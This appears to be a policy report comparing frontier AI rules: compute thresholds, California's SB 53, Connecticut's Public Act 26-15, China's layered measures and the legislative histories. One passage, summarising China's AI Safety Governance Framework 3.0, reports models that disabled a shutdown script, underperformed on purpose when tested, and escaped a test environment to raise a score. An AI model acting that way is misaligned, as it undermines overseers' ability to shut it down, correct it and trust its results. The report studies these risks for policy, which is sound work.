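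The figure is comparable with California's count. According to a clarification on X reported in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), it includes reinforcement learning. The post also quotes Kaplan's remark that many models used "considerably less". Kaplan's statement covers most models, not all of them. Another forum member guessed in reply that the largest models, such as Claude Fable, had exceeded 10^26, which would fit that statement.

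Duties attached to a model do not apply if the model is below the compute threshold. California requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, but a Claude model below the threshold is not legally a frontier model, even if it is one in the ordinary sense. Anthropic can still publish a report, as companies did before the statute existed, but California could not fine the company for not publishing one.

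Duties attached to the company last longer than duties attached to a model. California's definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model and sets no date when that status lapses. If Anthropic has ever trained one model above 10^26 operations, it remains a frontier developer while it releases smaller ones, and it must still have a framework and an anonymous channel for staff who raise concerns.

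Even so, these duties lose much of their content because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model. A framework that covered only the models above the limit would apparently satisfy the statute. A safety researcher who warned managers about a smaller but equally dangerous model might not be reporting a "catastrophic risk" and might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

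Connecticut has a similar problem, but its wording may offer a solution. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) uses the 10^26 figure only in its definition of a frontier developer. The section uses the term "frontier model" in its definition of catastrophic risk but never defines it. A court could therefore apply the whistleblower rules to any leading model from a company that qualifies, whatever that model's own compute total. The omission looks accidental, but it suits the facts of 2026 better than California's wording. However, Connecticut's definition of a frontier developer uses the present tense, covering a person who "trains" or "intends to train" a model above the limit, so a company that had moved permanently to smaller models might no longer be covered.

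A company that never crossed 10^26 would have neither kind of duty in any of the four states. Varga is in this situation, and Kaplan's statement shows that such a company could have a model near the frontier.

The EU's rules are less likely than California's to miss a model trained with less compute. A Claude model would fall below the EU's presumption only if its training used less than a tenth of California's compute threshold, and the Commission could still designate it. South Korea's rules have the same gap as California's because their threshold of 10^26 operations is a minimum that officials cannot waive for a particular model.

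David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, has attacked a draft federal bill that would set the threshold at the lower figure, 10^25, and that he says Anthropic wrote. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his view that the bill will eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use about 10^27, a hundred times as much. Kaplan's figures, published four days after those remarks, suggest that 10^25 is much closer to the frontier. But Sacks is probably right that more start-ups will cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper. Any threshold low enough to include the most efficient strong models will also include some weak ones.

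### Defining the company by its spending

One response is to base the threshold on a company's spending instead of on the number of operations used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample threshold, more than $1 billion a year spent on developing general-purpose AI, would cover Oakhurst. It would also cover Pellin if the start-up spent its investors' money fast enough, and Varga if its research department was large enough. A covered company's duties could then apply to all its models, including one trained with 4 × 10^25 operations and one it never released.

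According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. The bill covers companies that have spent at least $100 million in a year and at least $5 million on a single model. These lower thresholds would include many more companies than Ball and Ramakrishnan want.

A spending test can still miss a small company that builds cheaply on someone else's open model. It could also cover a company that spends heavily on products with little catastrophic risk, and companies would dispute which salaries and chips count as AI research. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, expressed reservations about thresholds based on a developer's size. It preferred training computation to other measures of cost, but advised combining it with other measures.

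SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers that meet both of its thresholds, so the second threshold can only remove developers from the list. If the duties instead applied to any developer that exceeded 10^26 operations *or* spent more than a set sum on AI research, they would also cover companies that the compute threshold misses. However, more companies would then have opposed the bill.

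A newer California bill picks companies by rank. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) describes a proposal, introduced in December 2026 by the state's attorney general and a senator, to limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI labs devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. A ranking does not go out of date the way a fixed threshold does. However, a company's rank depends on its rivals, so it might not know before starting a project whether the law would apply, and the sixth-fastest lab would be exempt even if it was only a month behind.

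### Capability triggers

The most direct test would be what a model can do, and the EU in principle already uses this test, with high-impact capabilities as its legal criterion. But a company learns what a model can do only by testing it during and after training, whereas it knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before it starts. Rules on security during training therefore need a trigger that works earlier than a capability test.

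Capability tests can also measure the wrong thing. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan wrote his essay in response to this proposal. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. The companies measured loss on different data and the test settings varied, so small gaps mean little, but the overall pattern is still a good reason not to base a legal limit on pretraining alone. Kaplan also warns that such a limit could push developers toward more reinforcement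 learning, which has its own safety risks.

Kaplan would instead test the finished model's capabilities and whether it can evade monitoring, and estimate how much AI contributes to building its successors. Independent evaluators would have access inside the labs. This would be a much better guide to danger than a count of training operations, but someone has to choose the tests and the cutoff scores, and companies could contest both. A law would avoid most of these problems if it used a low compute threshold to trigger notice and testing, then a capability test to decide who has the heavier duties. The EU's rules come closest to this.

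### Changing the limits

The EU and South Korea can change their thresholds without passing a new law. Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 threshold, or supplement it with benchmarks, through a delegated act, a type of regulation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. South Korea's government can change its thresholds by amending its decree.

In California, only the legislature can change the definitions that determine which developers SB 53 covers. Earlier drafts let the attorney general adjust them by regulation, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the final bill replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology to the legislature. New York, Illinois and Connecticut also set their thresholds in statute. New York's regulator can write rules requiring more information, but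 that power probably does not let it change which developers must provide it.

The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, less than a month after Kaplan's essay. Its public consultation closed on 1 June 2026, so the responses could not have used his figures. The department must align its advice with any federal definition, as far as that fits the statute's purposes. It must also consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, which is hard when coverage depends on computation. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training computation had typically been too high, and outsiders could not tell whether these models crossed the threshold until the developer told them.

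California may also change which developers it covers or what it requires of them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations in November for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", with independent testing both during training and after release. If legislators took those words literally, they would turn a frontier-only statute into a much broader law. Limiting the standards to frontier developers would avoid that, but the definition of a frontier developer would matter even more, because a company just below the threshold would escape mandatory testing as well as paperwork.

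## China's separate measures and its proposed comprehensive AI law

China has no broad AI law. It also has no statute that singles out frontier models, and therefore no computation threshold like those in the EU, South Korea and the American states. Its regulators, usually led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), write separate rules for each kind of AI that worries them. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Ng, a staff member of the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, describes the resulting system as layers that run from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Nearly all of its provisions on catastrophic risk are voluntary.

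### Rules for one kind of AI at a time

Four binding measures form the core of the system.

| Measure | In force | What it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Software that chooses what users see, such as news feeds | Let users turn off personalised recommendations; file influential algorithms with the CAC |
| "Deep synthesis" | January 2023 | Text, images, audio and video that AI makes or alters | Label content that could mislead; require consent for edits to a person's face or voice |
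| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Chatbots, image generators and similar services for the public in mainland China | Use lawful training data; assess and file services that could influence public opinion |
| Content labelling | September 2025 | AI-generated content | Put a visible label on the content and a hidden one in the file's metadata |

In a 2023 study, the Carnegie Endowment called information control a central goal of the first three measures, the third of which was then a draft. A case from August 2025 shows the kind of harm that concerns officials. Prosecutors in Shanghai found that a company's model would draw soldiers smoking, tattooed or in revealing clothes, according to an article in the prosecution service's newspaper (钟, 2026, *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*).

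The labelling rules may also help investigators. The same article reports that a university team used hidden labels to help trace a fake news story in 12 hours, compared with a previous average of 72 hours. That is one case, and many videos still have no label.

The generative AI measures exempt companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore let its own staff use a powerful model for months without having any duties under the measures. They have no equivalent of California's summaries of the risks from internal use.

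Regulators added two more sets of rules in April 2026, both described in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. One covers AI companions and bans virtual partners for children. The other requires universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they start. Some high-risk projects need a further expert review. The ethics rules come closest to a binding check on a model before it is trained. Their effect on frontier developers will depend on supporting standards that Chinese institutes have yet to write.

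### Filing and security assessment

Article 17 of the generative AI measures requires a security assessment and a filing if a service has "public opinion attributes" or could mobilise people. A company that wants to offer the public a general-purpose chatbot would probably have to do both.

The company assesses itself, mainly against a national standard published in April 2025. AI Safety in China explains that the standard lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and risks specific to certain fields. The company must filter its training data for these risks, train the model to avoid them, monitor users' prompts and filter the answers. The standards set numerical targets for much of this, such as fine-tuning the model on at least 200 examples for each risk, or 6,200 in all.

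It then submits its paperwork to the regulator, including its library of forbidden keywords and its test questions. The standard is officially "recommended", but the newsletter describes it as a requirement in practice because of this submission.

The filing system began with the recommendation rules, which gave companies ten working days after launch to file. For generative AI, filing seems to work more like a condition for launch. *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet Caixin, mentions companies' complaints about too many procedures before launch.

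If that is right, China has a routine official check on a model before the public can use it, which the EU, South Korea and the three American states lack. But the check leaves out most of the risks that frontier statutes address. An early technical document for the standard mentioned deception, self-replication, and the ability to create malware or biological and chemical weapons. The drafters removed that passage before the first public draft of the national standard and did not restore it in the final version. The regulator can therefore learn in detail how a chatbot responds to political questions without learning whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

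### Where frontier risks appear

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 to mention AI for the first time, effective 1 January 2026. The new article commits the state to supporting research and infrastructure, strengthening ethical standards and monitoring security risks more closely, according to China Services Info's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law highlighting safe AI development*. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the article has no detailed compliance duties, though it gives regulators a basis in statute for later rules. Frontier developers' obligations did not change when the article took effect.

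Chinese officials discuss catastrophic risk most openly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 writes under the CAC's guidance. The committee published the first version in September 2024 and has issued a new one every September since. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in the second version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

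The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is much more specific. Its preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and that people may be unable to predict or control the speed and direction of the technology. The framework describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that deliberately did worse when they detected a test, and a model that broke out of its test environment and into real computer systems to raise its score. It also covers attackers who use AI to build autonomous cyberweapons, and AI agents that start attacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. It notes that users can remove the safety mechanisms from open-source models, and that the developer cannot then repair every copy.

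The Chinese framework gives a more current account of frontier risk than the EU's Code of Practice, but unlike the Code, it has no legal duty behind it. On catastrophic risk, its principles call for research toward agreed guidelines. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compares the framework to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company, although it is not mandatory. A company that depends on the CAC's goodwill for its next filing would be unwise to ignore the framework, but doing so would not break the law.

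TC260's guidelines on responding to AI emergencies also refer only briefly to frontier risks, AI Safety in China reported. In 2026 the committee produced a 90-page report on autonomous agents that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. Most of it concerns everyday failures such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, though it includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

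Official interest in AI risks extends well beyond a standards committee. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control them, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Ignorance of the risks is therefore unlikely to explain why China has no binding frontier duties. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which covers an earlier version of the framework, offers a better explanation. It says the CAC became cautious about new binding law after the generative AI rules and used the yearly framework to keep its influence.

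### The law that keeps being postponed

The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft of a broad AI law in its legislative plans for both 2023 and 2024, for submission to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the body that passes most Chinese statutes. Several groups of legal scholars then published their own drafts, hoping to influence the official one.

Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote one draft, and a group led by Zhang Linghan at the China University of Political Science and Law wrote another, available in English as AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*. Zhang's draft supports open-source AI, which matters because so many of the leading open models are Chinese. In a 2025 essay, she and a colleague, He Jiaxin, proposed exempting open-source developers from duties such as filing, but only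 if they made no money from the model, published a risk assessment, included safeguards and repaired flaws. AI Safety in China doubts that developers could meet some of these conditions, since they cannot monitor or patch a model running on someone else's computer.

A third draft, from Nanjing University in April 2026, is only 13 pages long and leaves most details to later rules. Its list of high-risk activities includes AI that could trigger systemic risk through capabilities for mass dissemination, automated decisions, deep synthesis, "social mobilization" or spread across borders. This is the closest the draft comes to a rule on frontier models, and it concerns influence over the public more than weapons or loss of control. The draft also prohibits using AI for terrorism or to harm national security, but this rule covers uses rather than models. Its lead author, Chen Kun, has argued for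 four parallel laws, including one on risk regulation. Frontier duties would presumably go in that law, so even supporters of this "basic law" would need a second statute to address catastrophic risk.

By the time the Nanjing draft appeared, the State Council had dropped the reference to a draft AI Law from its plan for 2025, promising only to advance "legislative work for the healthy development of AI". Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) observed that the law had not become a higher priority. Zhang denied that the project had stalled. In two newspaper essays, she described a new approach in which legislators would add AI provisions to existing laws, such as the one on road traffic, pass small and quick regulations, and build toward an eventual comprehensive statute.

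The plan changed again in 2026, after state media published two articles that spring calling a unified law premature. On 11 May the State Council promised in a new plan to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on AI's healthy development. The Standing Committee's plan, released the same day, was more cautious. It provided for the relevant bodies to research and draft, with a review "depending on the circumstances", as Legal Daily reported in July. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, repeated the promise at a press conference on 3 November and called the proposed law "foundational". Caixin noted in its report that China still had no national AI statute.

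The passages Legal Daily quotes from the two plans do not mention frontier models or catastrophic risk. The latest scholarly draft, which Zhejiang University published in October 2026, does not seem to prioritize them either. Caixin's report on the draft begins with artists whose work companies use for training, liability for a chatbot's mistakes, and victims of fake videos. It adds that the draft is meant to reduce duplicate compliance and the burden on small firms. A comprehensive law like this could pass and still change little for frontier developers, as Colorado's 2024 Act did.

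### Why regulators prefer small measures, and what it costs

Legal Daily's interview with two scholars gives the fullest defence of the piecemeal method. Zhi Zhenfeng, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that uses of AI differ so much between industries that rules for one field at a time can be more precise, while a comprehensive law may end up as empty principles. South Korea's Article 32 is some evidence for this, since it took effect before the ministry had settled how to comply with it. Zhi also wants regulators to learn from court cases and local experiments before they fix anything in a national statute.

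The method is quick. The CAC published its draft rules on AI companions in December 2025, finished them in April 2026 and put them into force in July. The EU Act took about three years from proposal to publication. Small measures are also easier to correct. Between draft and final text, the CAC limited the companion rules to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, and it dropped a requirement for a human to take over the conversation when a user was at risk of suicide. Companies must instead take "necessary intervention measures" and alert a guardian or emergency contact. Corrections can evidently weaken a rule, as they can with the EU's Code.

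Dai Xin of Peking University told the same newspaper that regulators could reuse tools they had developed for social media, online games and e-commerce. This saved time, and it probably also explains the design of the filing system. A tool built to control what platforms publish is good at finding forbidden content but poor at measuring what an expert attacker could do with a model.

One drawback of China's separate measures is overlap, which companies complain about because each new measure can require similar paperwork. Another is their low legal rank. The generative AI measures are departmental rules, and a lawyer quoted by 钟 says that in a copyright dispute a court can use them to judge what care a company should have taken, but not as the direct legal basis for finding infringement. There are also gaps where no department sees a problem as its responsibility. 钟 warns that having each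 ministry manage its own field works badly for risks that cross fields, and catastrophic risk from a general-purpose model crosses nearly all of them.

The most serious weakness of the separate measures is that they impose no general duty. If the Hangzhou company's model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the company's keyword filter might block some of the obvious questions. But none of the four measures requires the company to test for that ability, protect the model's weights from theft, or hold back a release it considers dangerous. If the company published the weights, anyone could remove the filter. Criminal law would apply to whoever used the virus, but too late to prevent the harm.

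Zhi says legislators should understand how AI develops, how industry uses it, and how existing rules work before they write a comprehensive law. These are sensible conditions for rules on hiring software or medical devices. For frontier models they could justify waiting indefinitely, since the technology changes every few months. Waiting makes most sense when mistakes are small enough to learn from. 钟 describes the underlying problem as the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before its risks are clear and harder to control afterward.

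Zhi wants the rules on filing, transparency and security assessment moved into higher-ranking law within three to five years, which would give the system more authority over companies. But unless legislators also restored the frontier risks that the standard's drafters removed, companies would still be tested only on 31 other risks.

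## Which bills became law: broad and frontier-only bills, 2021 to 2026

China's cabinet can drop a bill from its yearly plan without a vote. In the EU, South Korea and the American states, legislators vote in public, and American governors usually give reasons for signing or vetoing a bill. These public records are the best evidence on whether frontier duties become law more often inside a broad bill or on their own. In the American states, most of the bills that failed had passed at least one chamber before a governor stopped them.

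### The EU and South Korea

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 assigned duties according to an AI system's intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no specific intended purpose, so the proposal hardly affected one until somebody built it into a high-risk product.

The Council first tried to fit such models into that scheme. Its December 2022 position extended the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers could use for high-risk purposes, and left the Commission to adapt the requirements later. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. By June 2023 the Parliament wanted duties for the models themselves. It would have required developers of what it called foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with help from independent experts. In negotiations that autumn,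 the Council and the Parliament moved toward reserving the strictest duties for the most capable models.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper arguing that the EU AI Act should regulate uses of AI and not the underlying technology. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and publish basic facts about their models, with no penalties at first. France had a promising developer in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha.

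France, Germany and Italy needed only one more ally to stop the chapter. Four or more member states can block a law in the Council if together they have more than 35 per cent of the EU's population, and these three have about 47 per cent.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after three days of talks. They kept binding duties for all general-purpose models and safety duties for those with systemic risk, exempted open models from some paperwork, and left the details to codes of practice. The codes were close to what the three governments had asked for, though backed by legal duties and fines. Ambassadors from all 27 countries approved the text in February 2024, and the Parliament passed it in March by 523 votes to 46.

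The chapter probably survived because the Act was broad. The Parliament insisted on rules for models, and governments that blocked them would have risked losing an Act they had spent more than two years negotiating. If the Commission had proposed a separate law on frontier models, the same three governments could have opposed it with little risk. But the broad design also gave them their best argument against the chapter, because the original proposal had regulated uses and not technology.

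South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 earlier bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it almost unanimously on 26 December 2024, about three weeks after the president's failed attempt to impose martial law. The act promoted the AI industry, and the frontier duty in Article 32 affected no Korean developer at the time, so few people in South Korea had a reason to oppose it.

### Colorado and Connecticut in 2024

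On 8 May 2024, the last day of the legislative session in both states, the Colorado and Connecticut Houses of Representatives each had a broad AI bill waiting for a vote. Both bills mainly aimed to make developers of AI used for important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

Colorado's House passed its bill that day by 41 votes to 22, and the Senate accepted the House's changes, according to the Colorado General Assembly's record. Senators had first seen the bill only four weeks earlier. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), the text as introduced, set a start date of July 2025. Over those four weeks, legislators moved the date to February 2026 and removed the duties on developers of general-purpose models.

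Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill on 17 May and criticised it in the same document. He considered its guardrails, limitations and "long timeline for implementation" adequate for him to sign, according to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*. But he worried about the effect on Colorado's technology industry, disliked that the law covered discriminatory results regardless of intent, and thought that AI regulation belonged at the federal level. He asked industry leaders and others to use the almost two years before the law took effect to "fine tune the provisions", as Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) also reported.

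State Senator James Maroney, a Democrat who had become the Connecticut legislature's specialist on AI, took Senate Bill 2 through the Senate on 24 April by 24 votes to 12, with every Republican opposed, but the House never voted on it. The governor, Ned Lamont, was also a Democrat, but he thought the bill was premature and might damage the state's economy. Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024) explains that he could stop it without a veto because the Speaker of the House, Matt Ritter, controlled whether the House would vote. Ritter had told Maroney that he was unlikely to call a vote unless the bill's first seven sections met the governor's concerns. Maroney narrowed the bill, but not enough. Ritter then said that the governor's staff would have to state openly that Lamont would veto it. The Associated Press (2024) reported that a veto threat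 ended the bill in the last days of the session.

Lamont's main objection was to Connecticut going first. He said states should act together if Washington would not, and that "you shouldn't have one state doing it", according to Fortune (2024). Polis faced a similar bill and had much the same worry about a patchwork of state laws, but he was willing to enact the bill first and fix it later.

Neither bill would have addressed catastrophic risk. Connecticut's bill counted makers of general-purpose systems as "developers", according to a summary by the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), but its duties were about discrimination. It would also have set up a task force to recommend rules on general-purpose AI, according to the Forum's *Setting the Stage*.

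### Connecticut again, Virginia and Texas in 2025

Maroney returned in 2025 with a new Senate Bill 2, this time with a section on general-purpose models. MultiState's *The Return of Connecticut's SB 2* singled out that section as a departure from Colorado's law. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025) explains that developers would have had to give their business customers the documents they needed to assess the impact of their own high-risk systems and to understand and monitor the model's output. This duty would not have stopped a developer from selling a model that helped people make weapons.

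On 14 May 2025 Maroney and four Republican senators agreed on an amendment that removed the general-purpose section, the duty of reasonable care and the duties of developers, according to a later analysis by the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research. The amendment also deleted the term "algorithmic discrimination", although preventing such discrimination had been the reason for the bill. Senator Gary Winfield, a Democrat, voted for the amended bill but said that it had "a glaring hole in it", according to CT Mirror (2025), a nonprofit news site.

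The cuts won over seven of the eleven Republicans, and the Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 4. Lamont still feared "a patchwork quilt of regulations" with Connecticut stricter and broader than most. He again threatened a veto, and the House again did not vote. Legislators did pass a ban on fake sexual images of real people and approve some money for AI education, as CT Mirror (2025) reported that July.

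By February 2025, legislators in ten states were considering bills like Colorado's, according to MultiState. Virginia's legislature passed one of them, House Bill 2094, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March. He argued that the bill would reduce jobs and investment in the state, that it was too rigid for a fast-moving industry, and that it would fall hardest on small firms and start-ups without large legal departments. He also said Virginia already had laws against discrimination and misuse of data. Democrats held 51 of the 100 seats in the House of Delegates and 21 of the 40 in the Senate, far short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto. HB 2094 had no catastrophic-risk rules either, so the veto blocked none of the rules that a frontier statute would contain.

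In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, replaced his own broad bill, House Bill 1709, with House Bill 149 in March 2025. HB 1709 would have required impact assessments and loosely defined the decisions it covered. HB 149 dropped nearly all the duties on private businesses and instead prohibited a few kinds of deliberate misconduct, such as developing AI intended to encourage suicide or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. It also created a "sandbox" programme in which companies can test products under relaxed rules. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025.

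A rule that depends on intent does little to regulate frontier models. If a model helped a stranger make a virus, its developer would not have broken the Texas law, because the developer did not intend that outcome.

### How Connecticut finally passed a broad bill

Maroney's third attempt, Senate Bill 5 of 2026, became law in less than four months. The Senate passed it on 21 April by 32 votes to 4, the same margin as the year before. This time the House passed it too, on 1 May, by 131 votes to 17. Lamont signed it on 27 May, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's bill history, though Wiley Rein gives the date as 29 May.

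The Senate margin had not changed, so the explanation must lie with the governor. Lamont had his own bills that year, on children's use of social media and chatbots and on a regulatory sandbox, and Maroney put parts of them into SB 5. CT Mirror interprets this as a sign that Lamont was willing to tie the fate of his legislation to Maroney's. The House agreed to vote once the two men had a deal. The state's attorney general, William Tong, had supported Maroney's ideas since the first days of the session.

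Maroney also scaled back his proposals. After two years of work on general duties for anyone who used AI in important decisions, he wrote separate rules on hiring, companion chatbots and whistleblowers. CT Mirror (2026) observed that this approach mostly avoided new requirements for the state's businesses, the issue that had stopped the earlier bills. In Pluribus News' *Connecticut legislators pass sweeping AI bill*, Maroney explained that the governor's office had asked legislators to take out a section under which employers would have had to give their reasons for adverse decisions.

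The bill came to cover more subjects as its duties became lighter. Its roughly 40 sections dealt with subjects as different as layoff notices, teacher training and labels for AI-generated images. Senator Henri Martin, a Republican, suggested doing less and keeping it simple. Maroney replaced the whole text on the day of the Senate vote, and another Republican, Rob Sampson, complained that it was the third or fourth such replacement in about 24 hours. Maroney explained that time was short and "we're trying to combine where we can."

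In 2024 Lamont wanted to wait for other states. *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2026) quotes him as saying that Connecticut could no longer wait for Washington. The announcement covers addictive social media, chatbots and suicidal users, AI in hiring, job training and the sandbox, but does not mention frontier developers. The rules for those developers became law as part of a bill the governor wanted for other reasons, which is what supporters of broad bills hope will happen.

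### The frontier section of Public Act 26-15

The enacted law, Public Act 26-15, runs to 74 pages, and its frontier rules take up about five of them, all in Section 2. Roughly half of those five pages are definitions. In the text published by the Connecticut General Assembly, the section has three requirements:

- A frontier developer may not have or enforce a rule, policy or contract that lets it punish employees for whistleblowing that state law already protects. The same applies to punishing safety staff who reasonably believe that the company's conduct poses a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk.
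- By 1 January 2027 a large frontier developer must have an anonymous channel for safety staff to report such dangers. It must give "reasonable updates" to the person who reported, and share reports with its directors and officers at least quarterly, except any whom the report accuses.
- A frontier developer must tell its safety staff about these rights, either with a workplace notice or in writing every year.

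The first and third requirements took effect on 1 October 2026 (Lockhart, 2026, *New CT AI, data privacy laws go into effect Oct. 1*). A company that breaks any of the requirements faces a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. The attorney general can also ask for a court order, which would stay in force during an appeal and probably matters more to a rich company than the penalty.

Section 2 does not require companies to publish a safety framework, report on new models, report incidents to the state or undergo an audit. Connecticut officials would learn of a dangerous model only if an employee, the company or a journalist told them.

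The first requirement also has a drafting problem, because it prohibits rules, policies and contracts that permit retaliation but does not separately prohibit retaliation. Suppose a researcher reports internally that a new model can help design a pathogen, and her manager dismisses her for it. If no company policy authorised the dismissal, the company could argue that it had not breached the section, though a court might well treat the dismissal itself as evidence of a policy. Connecticut's general whistleblower law might not help her, since it protects people who report illegal conduct to the authorities. She reported to her employer, and the danger she reported may not have been illegal. Section 2 also gives her no right to sue, whereas California's statute would.

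An earlier version of the bill was stronger. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) describes the text a committee had approved by the start of April. That text would have required a large developer to investigate every report and, if the danger was real, to "immediately take action" to eliminate it. Whoever made the report would have received monthly updates until the company reached a conclusion. The committee's definition of catastrophic risk also included a model evading the control of its developer or user, as California's does.

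The version the Senate passed on 21 April contained none of this. The enacted text does not require monthly updates, though Davis Wright Tremaine's (2026) summary of the law still describes them. Under the final definition, a model that escapes its developer's control poses a catastrophic risk only if it also gives expert help with a weapon, or commits a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes without human oversight.

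The most important deletion was the duty to eliminate the danger, because no other duty in the bill would have required a frontier developer to make anything safer. Neither the CT Mirror's account of the debates nor the governor's statements mention its removal. A 40-section bill on children, jobs and chatbots can enact frontier rules that few legislators have studied, but the same inattention makes those rules easy to weaken. Senators received the final text on the day of the vote, so a supporter of the stronger version would have had only hours to notice the change and object.

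### SB 1047 and its veto

California's frontier-only bills had a much more public fight. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

- protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely;
- write a safety plan before training began, and follow it;
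- assess before release whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure;
- keep the model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026.

Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024 to keep it from failing. He removed provisions for a new state agency for frontier models and criminal penalties for lying to it. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that they had prevented it. Reasonable care is a lower standard, and courts know it well. The attorney general could no longer seek civil penalties for careless safety practices before they had caused harm or an imminent threat, but a court could still order a company to change them. The legislature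 passed the amended bill by large majorities at the end of August.

Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill's scope. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he thought smaller, specialised ones might prove equally or more dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions, without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

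These arguments favor a use-based law, and a supporter of broad regulation could have made most of them. Kaplan's figures from December 2026, which show leading Claude models below 10^26 operations, have strengthened the first objection. But the explanation is hard to accept as complete, because a year after giving it Newsom signed a frontier-only law with the same computation threshold.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

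On the day of the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state on rules for frontier models. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025 and recommended transparency, outside checks, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53, which at first only protected whistleblowers and created a public computing cluster. In July, following the experts' advice, he added a duty to publish a safety framework.

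In September, legislators made further concessions by removing yearly independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raising the revenue limit for the heavier duties. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed its predecessor. He presented the law as a way to protect the public while the AI industry kept growing, and as a response to inaction in Congress.

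SB 53 kept SB 1047's compute threshold but dropped its strictest duties. The expert report must have helped too, since it let Newsom sign a bill he had effectively commissioned. We can't tell from this one sequence whether he would have signed SB 53 without the report, or SB 1047 with it.

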